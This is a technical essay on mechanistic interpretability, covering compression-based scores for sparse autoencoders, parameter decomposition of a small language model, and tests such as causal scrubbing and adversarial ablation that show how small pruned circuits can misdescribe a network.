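The three disputed words are easier to define for a narrower object, the activations at one place in a network. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending these activations to a friend. The parts are the entries of an SAE's dictionary, a part is active when its number is not zero, and the length is the size of the message. The message consists of the active features for each token, plus the dictionary, which the friend needs only once. With enough data, the dictionary's share becomes negligible. The rest is at most about

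L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits per token

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each one's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Lowering L₀ usually requires a larger D, so this score sets a limit on sparsity that the sparsity penalty lacks. Here are three ways to send the activations of GPT-2 small, with B at 7 bits.

| Message | Numbers sent | Choice of entries | Bits per token |
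|---|---|---|---|
| The 768 activations as they are | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them. With addition, the SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison is also uneven, because this SAE captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two messages lose nothing. The last row also leaves out a dictionary that would be impossible to send. Sharkey objected to this dictionary because its size doesn't become negligible as the data grow.

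They tested the score on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths that reconstruct the images equally well. Narrow SAEs used many small fragments or blurs for each digit, and very wide ones came close to storing whole digits from the dataset. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest message, and its features look like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because the score isn't defined in terms of strokes.

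The score also gives a rule for feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An SAE can have one entry for each, or three entries, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Three entries always lower the average number of active features, so a sparsity penalty favours them. Measured in bits, each entry contributes the entropy of its on-off pattern, which is 0.469 bits per token for an entry active 10% of the time.

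| How often A and B occur together | Two entries | Three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 9% (nearly always) | 0.938 bits | 0.598 bits |

The two-entry dictionary is shorter when A and B are independent, so the split is wasteful, but the combination is worth giving its own entry when they nearly always occur together.

Related features can shorten the description further. Suppose "bird" is active on 1% of tokens and "animal" on 10%, and "bird" is active only when "animal" is. The message can then leave out "bird" on every token where "animal" is inactive, which reduces the bits needed for "bird" from 0.081 per token to 0.047. The ordinary SAE cannot use this rule, so Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging dictionaries as trees.

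They don't think compression is enough, because a short description isn't necessarily readable. A good file compressor, for example, shortens a message by making every part depend on the others, and nobody can read the result. They therefore add a separate requirement called independent additivity, under which the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader of a 25,000-entry dictionary would have to consider over 300 million pairs, before getting to groups of three.

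### Decomposing the weights

The natural next step was to compress the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, each a complete set of weights with the same shape as the network's own. One component could hold all of a fact such as "the sky is blue", and nothing else, even if that fact is spread over many neurons in several layers.

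They require the components to add up to the network's weights. Only a few components should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which here means that its weight matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix is about as simple as a matrix can be, with a single read vector and a single write vector.

The last two requirements come from a bit count. To describe what the network uses on an input, we name each active component and state how strongly it matters. With C components and α bits of precision, an input costs

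sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

This formula determines whether two pieces should be merged into one component. If C = 1,024 and α = 8, naming a component takes 10 bits, so a rank-one component takes 18 bits each time it is active and a rank-two component takes 26. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, 80 use both of two rank-one pieces and each piece is used alone on 10. As separate components, the pieces are active 180 times and take 3,240 bits. As one rank-two component, they are active 100 times and take 2,600 bits, so they should be merged. If only 10 inputs use both pieces and each is used alone on 45, separate components take 1,980 bits and a merged one takes 2,600, so they should stay separate. But with α = 1, the merged description is shorter in the second case too, at 1,200 bits compared with 1,210. Braun and colleagues accept that α sets the resolution of the decomposition.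 At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and when α is very large, every component has rank one.

Gradient descent can't minimise a rank or a count of active components directly, so they train on a substitute. For each input, they use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. They keep the highest-scoring few, add them up, and run the network with only those weights. The loss is

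error in the sum of all components + β × mismatch in the output when only the few run + α × a penalty that favours low rank

where β sets the weight of the middle term. They call the method attribution-based parameter decomposition.

Braun and colleagues first tested the method on the toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its weights form a table with two rows and a column for each feature. If only the third feature is present, only the third column matters, so the natural components are the five single columns. The method found them, with almost exactly the right directions (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but lengths about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition could not have done this, because it splits a table with two rows into at most two pieces. Training was fragile at this size, and they had to change how they calculated the attributions to get the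 result. A network with 40 features in 10 dimensions was easier to train.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 functions, each of the form x + ReLU(x) for a different input x, with only 50 hidden units, none of which is dedicated to a single function. The method still found a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers switched off a random half of the components but kept the ones an input needed, the output changed only a little. When the needed components were also switched off, the error was large. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 units were spread over two layers.

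These are small networks whose correct decomposition was known in advance. The method was too sensitive to its settings to move straight to a language model. Someone could also cheat on the first two requirements by writing one unrelated expert network for each task, then adding a last component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components would sum to the network, and one expert would handle each input, but we would learn nothing from them about how the network works. To rule this out, unused components must be harmless in any combination, not only when all of them are off. The cheating solution fails this requirement because turning on the last component without the other experts would wreck the output.

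### A decomposition of a language model

Several of the same researchers, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, made that requirement part of the training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. It splits each of 24 weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents, plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact, and leaves the embedding whole. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can represent features in superposition.

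A second network learns to predict how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. This importance is the lowest strength the piece can be given during training, so a piece with importance 1 stays fully on and a piece with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training tests many settings within these limits and penalises any change in the model's output. Some settings are random, and others come from an adversary that uses gradients to search for the settings that change the output most. Training also pushes the importances down, so a piece stays important only if the output depends on it.

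Rank one turned out to be too weak a guarantee of simplicity. Two pieces with the same write vector add up to another rank-one piece, even if they respond to different things on different inputs. This is the exact merge of nodes with proportional outgoing weights, but here it is undesirable because the merged piece does two jobs and counts as one. The method therefore uses a penalty that grows faster than the frequency with which a piece is needed. If the penalty were the square of the frequency, a piece needed on 2% of tokens would incur twice the total penalty of two pieces needed on 1% each.

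The researchers provided 38,912 pieces, and the model used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 mattered at each token, about 2% of those in use. Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 takes roughly 1,440 bits, but describing the pieces themselves takes far more. Each contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the table it comes from, so the full set has between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the tables they replace have 28 million. The full description is therefore about as long as the network, much as the commenter on *Sparsify* predicted. The description is shorter when it covers a single token, because the 205 pieces that matter there contain fewer than a million numbers.

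How well the pieces stand in for the model depends on which of them are on.

| Pieces switched on | Loss on new text (nats per token) | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths within the limits | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss. The 8% figure is close to the roughly 10% recovered by inserting a very large SAE at a single place in GPT-4, even though the method here replaces every table except the embedding.

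The adversary can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that destroy the output. After 20 steps of search, the worst setting it found had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the model, and after 320 steps the divergence was 40. The researchers would like more robustness, but not complete robustness. A determined adversary can add up harmless interference from unused parts until it matters, so a test that required complete robustness would reject even a correct decomposition. They don't know how much robustness to require, but suggest asking for as much as one's intended edits and ablations will need.

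The strict rule helps with the dispute over one-feature-per-input dictionaries because it excludes their equivalent here, a lookup table with a separate piece for every text. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own text and is ignored on all others. The table passes if unused pieces are simply off, but fails if they can be on in any combination, because the pieces for other texts then interfere. In practice, the number of pieces in use stayed about the same when the researchers varied the supply from half to four times the original number, whereas the number of transcoder features kept growing with dictionary size. The part counts for the SAE and transcoder circuits all depended on the size of the dictionary.

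Other comparisons with transcoders were less decisive. At the same sparsity, the pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders under three ways of counting what is active, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective. A language model rated the two about equally coherent once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In the attention layers, most of the pieces that form queries and keys extend over several heads, so they don't match the heads that circuit studies usually count.

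The researchers also edited a single piece by hand. They chose one that matters at the start of an emoticon and changed its write vector so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and they say they picked a favourable case.

### What the language decides

Every total above depends on a language somebody chose, so bits are less objective than they may seem next to λ. In the earlier example, 1,000 kinds of object combine 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes. Suppose each dictionary entry takes 100 bits to define. A dictionary with 30 entries then takes 3,000 bits, and one that memorises all 1,000 kinds takes 100,000. Naming one entry out of 1,000 takes 10 bits per object, while naming three out of 30, one at a time, takes 14.7. After about 20,000 objects, the dictionary that memorises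 has the shorter total. But if the language has a rule that each object has exactly one colour, one shape and one size, the three names take 3.3 bits each. Both dictionaries then need the same number of bits per object, and the smaller one has the shorter total however many objects there are. The better dictionary is sure to have the shorter total only when the language already reflects how the objects vary.

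Description length depends on the choice of language even among general programming languages. The shortest programs for the same object in two such languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator between the languages. That difference hardly matters for a huge object, but a translator can easily be longer than the description of a circuit with nine edges. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

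The choice of what to describe matters as much as the choice of description language. SAEs shorten the description of activations, and parameter decomposition shortens the description of the weights in use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls a short description of the weights only a proxy for the real target, a short description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinearities. The paper has no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Describing the weights of two rank-one pieces takes the same number of bits, even if one piece passes through a few hidden units that stay active and the other through thousands that switch on and off.

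A short description may also be useless to a reader. In the discussion of *Sparsify*, Sharkey separated mathematical descriptions, which might list the features a text activates (12, 408 and 9,031), from semantic ones, which explain what those features mean. Bits measure only the mathematical kind. In an extreme case, a few lines of code and the starting number (seed) of a random number generator can exactly reproduce a network with random weights. Similarly, if we have to send the dataset anyway, we can add a trained network's training script and random seed, and the friend can rebuild every weight. The script may be shorter than any circuit, but running it repeats all the computation of training and produces the same unexplained network.

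## When a small circuit misdescribes the network

A small circuit can be easy to read and give the right answers, yet describe a computation that the network doesn't perform. The risk is greatest when someone searches for the smallest circuit that passes a test, because a circuit can pass without working the way the network does.

### Removing nodes whose effects cancel

A search can make a circuit smaller by removing important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. Suppose 40 nodes each add a random amount between −1 and 1 to the score of the right answer. There are 2⁴⁰ sets of nodes to remove, about a trillion. Removing most of these sets would change the score by only a few units, so we can expect hundreds of millions of them to change it by less than 0.001. A typical one contains about 20 nodes, each of which raises or lowers the score by about 0.5 on average. The circuit without them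 scores almost the same as the full network, even though every one of them affects the answer.

Each new kind of prompt makes accidental circuits harder to find, because the effects have to cancel on those prompts too. If the 40 nodes have unrelated effects on each kind of prompt, about 100,000 sets of nodes pass on two kinds, and about 30 pass on three. Accidental circuits are therefore easiest to find when a task has few distinct cases and the network has many nodes, as in many circuit studies.

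In a comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition argued that ablation with zeros or averages can give nearly any result with very few nodes if the graph is large enough. The researcher's group had seen similar problems when pruning its own graphs. The researcher had not checked whether recent work on neurons had the same problem, but suspected that it did.

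Gao and colleagues defend ablation with averages partly by arguing that pushing a network into an unusual state should harm performance much more often than it helps. That is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen in advance, but a search favors the sets for which the unusual state helps.

The post also cites earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. One commenter objected that searching enough random scraps of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, and that this doesn't show real screws have no purpose. The objection is right, but it also implies that a small circuit with a good score is weak evidence by itself.

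### A replication of the weight-sparse circuits

The post's author tested how serious this problem is by replicating Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers. The author trained two-layer models on short, simple stories. One was dense, and the other three were wider, with between one weight in 64 and one in 500 nonzero. There were three tasks:

- After "when leo ran to the beach,", the model should choose "he" rather than "she".
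- After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", it should choose "him", to match the first name. This is a simplified version of IOI.
- At the end of a short sentence, it should choose between a question mark and a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the third, only two did, and the reduction was smaller. The comparison is rough because the number of nonzero weights ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

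The circuits also looked sensible. In one for the simplified IOI task, an attention head attends most strongly to the start of the sentence, where the first name is, and picks up that name's gender. A node then lowers the score of "him" if the name is female. But four further tests suggested that circuits like this can misdescribe the model.

#### A nonsense task

The author changed the pronoun task so that the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model had no reason to learn this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the target. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

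The author found the difference somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that the model contains something specific to pronouns. But it also means that a circuit's size has to be compared with a baseline. If a real task had needed 30 nodes in this model, that would have been little evidence that the model had learned it.

#### Missing attention and changed meanings

One pronoun circuit omits how the model finds the name. It contains a single attention head but none of that head's query or key nodes, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every token. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit still works because its value nodes are strongly active on names and barely active elsewhere. In a seven-token prompt, the signal from the name arrives at a seventh of its full strength, but with the right sign.

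Other nodes behaved differently in the pruned and full models. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another node's activation at the last token indicated whether the first name was female in the pruned model, but didn't depend on the first name in the full model. A third separated questions from statements only after pruning. A researcher who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would have mislabelled what they do in the full model.

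#### The wrong rule

For the simplified IOI task, the author pruned the network using sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these sentences, but they give different answers when the genders match.

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her |

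The largest model the author tested this way was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The author ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the circuits from these runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule.

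Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would have ruled these circuits out, but only someone who had already thought of the second rule would know to add them. Repeating the search from different random starts is an easier check. If the resulting circuits behave differently on new prompts, at least some of them must misdescribe the model.

#### Help from normalisation

Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit look better than it is. Suppose the full model's residual stream has length 50 before the final normalisation, with a component of 10 in the direction that favours the right answer. Dividing by the length gives 0.2. A pruned circuit might contribute only 2 in that direction, but if the stream's length has fallen to 4, normalisation gives 0.5. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, although it supplies only a fifth of the original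 signal.

To prevent this, the author ran the full model first and used its normalisation factors in the pruned one. In the example, the circuit would then get 2/50, or 0.04. With this change, circuits became much larger at the same loss. On same-gender prompts, they generalised better than before in the largest model tested but worse in a smaller one, which surprised the author. All runs for a given model and task shared one set of pruning settings, so luck in the choice of settings may explain the difference.

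After pruning a model, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift its output scores, because pruned models often give badly calibrated probabilities. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

#### How far the criticism goes

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. It draws the broader lesson that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by circuit size and task loss.

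Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages, while the replication's author used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, the author thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. We therefore don't know how often the original method makes the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted new errors in the unpruned model, and the replication's circuits lack such evidence.

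The author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because the pruning step doesn't directly optimise task performance, but wants someone to check. The transcoders used to build these graphs may introduce errors of their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy model of Boolean logic in which the true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders in this model could rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which reproduced the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps.

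Training for sparsity could produce a circuit that omits a step the network performs. Suppose one MLP block computes "Texas" from "Dallas", and a later block computes "Austin" from "Texas". An accurate account needs two active features, but a single cross-layer feature that detects "Dallas" could supply both "Texas" and "Austin". Training that penalises active features favours the single feature. Swapping Texas for California in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, would reveal the missing step.

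### Causal scrubbing

The replication suggests first finding a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the pruning method to do well on it, and finally checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. One simple measure didn't work well. It took the 20 or so nodes whose removal did the most damage to the task and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes had dense activations that were hard to interpret. These nodes may only have kept later activations in their usual range, much as a constant would.

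Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test, in which a researcher has to state what each node represents as well as which nodes matter. Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B represents the same for the second, and node D combines them. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number don't matter.

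This hypothesis implies that two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

- Activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work on the other.
- Anything supposedly irrelevant should be replaceable with its value on any input. Node C can take its activation from (1, 2, 9), for example.

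Causal scrubbing makes many of these replacements at once, working backwards from the output and choosing the other inputs at random. If the hypothesis is right, performance should barely change.

Redwood Research replaces a node's activation with its activation on another input, rather than its average, because the average may be a value that never occurs. If a node is 1 on half of inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, and training didn't determine how later layers should respond to 0. An activation from another input removes the information about the current input but is still a value the node normally takes.

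This test could expose the wrong pronoun rule even without same-gender prompts. If only the second name mattered, we could replace the first name's activations with those from any other prompt without making the model less accurate. But the full model relies on the first name, so the replacement would make its answers much less accurate.

#### How well explanations do

Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On its scale, 100% is the normal model's performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. A hypothesis about which three heads matter and what two of them depend on recovered 88%. When the researchers also specified what the third head depends on, the figure fell to 72%. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

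The standard account of induction did worse. In a two-layer model with only attention, a simple version of the induction circuit recovered 35% of performance on web text chosen because induction was likely to help. Adding more routes for information, such as letting the second-layer head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%. The test used the actual next token, which wasn't always the one induction would predict, so it also covered what determines when the model uses induction. The two-head circuit still summarizes the idea well, but it leaves out much of what the heads do on real text.

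Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". To test the first condition, they replaced each node's activation with one of two values, which checks whether anything matters beyond the node being on or off. This worked for some tasks but not all. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, one node in the bracket circuit distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. They tested the second condition using averages, which is a weaker test than the full version. Early results suggested that the full version was much harder to pass.

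They also explain why they didn't use values from a paired prompt. In the task about variable types, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Causal scrubbing avoids this problem by drawing replacements from the whole dataset.

#### What causal scrubbing can miss

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. On opposite-gender prompts, "the first name is male" and "the second name is female" are true of exactly the same sentences. A researcher who gives a node the wrong label will get the same replacements and the same score as with the right one.

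A test of whether a circuit reproduces the network's output can also accept an incomplete explanation. Suppose one group of heads adds 5 to the right answer's score and another group subtracts 2, for a total of 3. An explanation that omits the second group and accounts for only 3 of the first group's 5 points will appear complete. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result most, which would reveal the omitted heads.

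Another drawback is that the test requires a precise hypothesis about every important node, whereas a pruning algorithm produces only a list of nodes. The replication's author thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but possibly too strict. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote that few people had adopted it, partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and says the results were part of why his team stopped working on interpretability. Another commenter replied that the method had been used fairly successfully on toy models, and that published accounts of modular arithmetic had held up well under it.

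### Ablating subsets at random or by an adversary

Another test needs only the list of nodes. It removes some of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them. Suppose a search has excluded two nodes that add 3 and −3 to the score. Removing both has no effect. But if the test independently gives each node an even chance of being removed, it will remove exactly one of them half the time, and the score will change by 3.

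Randomly chosen subsets of the excluded nodes may miss a rare combination that raises the loss a lot. A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* recommends using an adversary, like the one in parameter decomposition, to search for the subset that raises the loss most. The commenter adds that this makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation factors, because a circuit can't depend on an unusually short residual stream if the adversary can switch the excluded nodes back on.

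In the XOR network from earlier, the circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both give the right output, x₂, when everything else is off. But switching v₂ back on changes the output of {v₁} to x₁ ⊕ x₂, and switching v₁ back on changes the output of {v₂, v₄} to 0. Any excluded node that is ever 1 can change the output in this way, and only v₆ is always 0, so the smallest circuit that passes this test is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. It is five times as large as {v₁}, but it includes every node that affects the output.

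Without a restriction, the adversary can make a good circuit fail by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the score at random on every prompt. An adversary that can choose a new subset for each prompt will remove the roughly 500 nodes that raise the score, which lowers it by about 5. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch. In a batch of 64 prompts, each node's effects mostly cancel, so removing the best subset lowers the average score by only about 0.5.

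The restriction reduces the problem, but a longer search can still find more damage, as it did in the decomposition of a four-layer language model. Researchers therefore have to decide how much damage to tolerate. The test also takes more computation than ordinary ablation, because every candidate circuit needs its own search for a damaging subset.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

A faithful search might still find several different circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with a two-input XOR network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

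Researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that matched its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500.

One reason for the large number is that a neuron can have more than two activation levels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.75. Both descriptions are consistent with the activations, but describing all three levels would avoid choosing a threshold.

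Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They replaced the values of a group of neurons with those from another input, changed the matching variable in the algorithm, and compared the network's output with the algorithm's. For a perfect match, the outputs must agree for every pair of inputs. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found both, in a total of 159 places.

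Other experiments gave similar results:

- When the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700.
- No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where an algorithm fitted.
- Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.
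- In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Most of the circuit counts are lower limits, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to save time. But not all of these explanations conflict. In one XOR network described in the appendix, two of the four matching formulas are ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ (A ∨ B) and ¬((A ∧ B) ∨ ¬(A ∨ B)). They use the same neurons and differ only in which values are treated as true and false. In the same network, either of two neurons could represent A ∨ B, because the network does compute A ∨ B twice.

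*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) examined when networks have many equivalent circuits, using small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers gave significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor of it. On simpler tasks, networks settled on one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. This is awkward for circuit research, which often uses simple tasks in large models, although nobody has shown that the pattern holds for language models.

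### Can simplicity break the tie?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

Even a circuit that is clearly the smallest can misdescribe the network. In the XOR network, {v₁} is the smallest circuit and gives the right answers on its own, but it wrongly implies that removing v₂ from the full network would have no effect.

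Simplicity is more useful once a stricter test has ruled out such circuits. Only two sets of nodes in this network pass the adversarial test, v₁ to v₅ and all six. Choosing the smaller set drops only v₆, which never does anything. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so we don't know how many of their 85 circuits would pass an adversarial test. An adversarial test wouldn't resolve the ambiguity about gates, because that ambiguity concerns what the nodes mean.

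They suggest using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The simple model must account for every state of the detailed one, and anything it leaves out must be justified. Geiger (2025) develops a version that allows degrees of faithfulness and covers both circuit analysis and causal scrubbing.

### Accepting more than one description

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

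Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions work by activating pathways that are normally dormant, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that their explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour. The two groups partly disagreed about what an explanation is for.

The pragmatic view works well for some of the ambiguity in the XOR networks. If two algorithms both predict the effect of every swap on the neurons they describe, someone who only wants to predict those swaps can use either. But this view doesn't justify using the wrong pronoun circuits, which give wrong predictions when the two names have the same gender. Someone who defends a circuit on pragmatic grounds therefore needs to say which prompts and interventions it covers, and to test it on examples that weren't used to find it.

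Some interpretability tools haven't yet met this standard. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict how its behaviour will change when someone edits the prompt. AI agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The experiment didn't test circuits, but it shows how researchers could check whether an explanation helps them predict behaviour.
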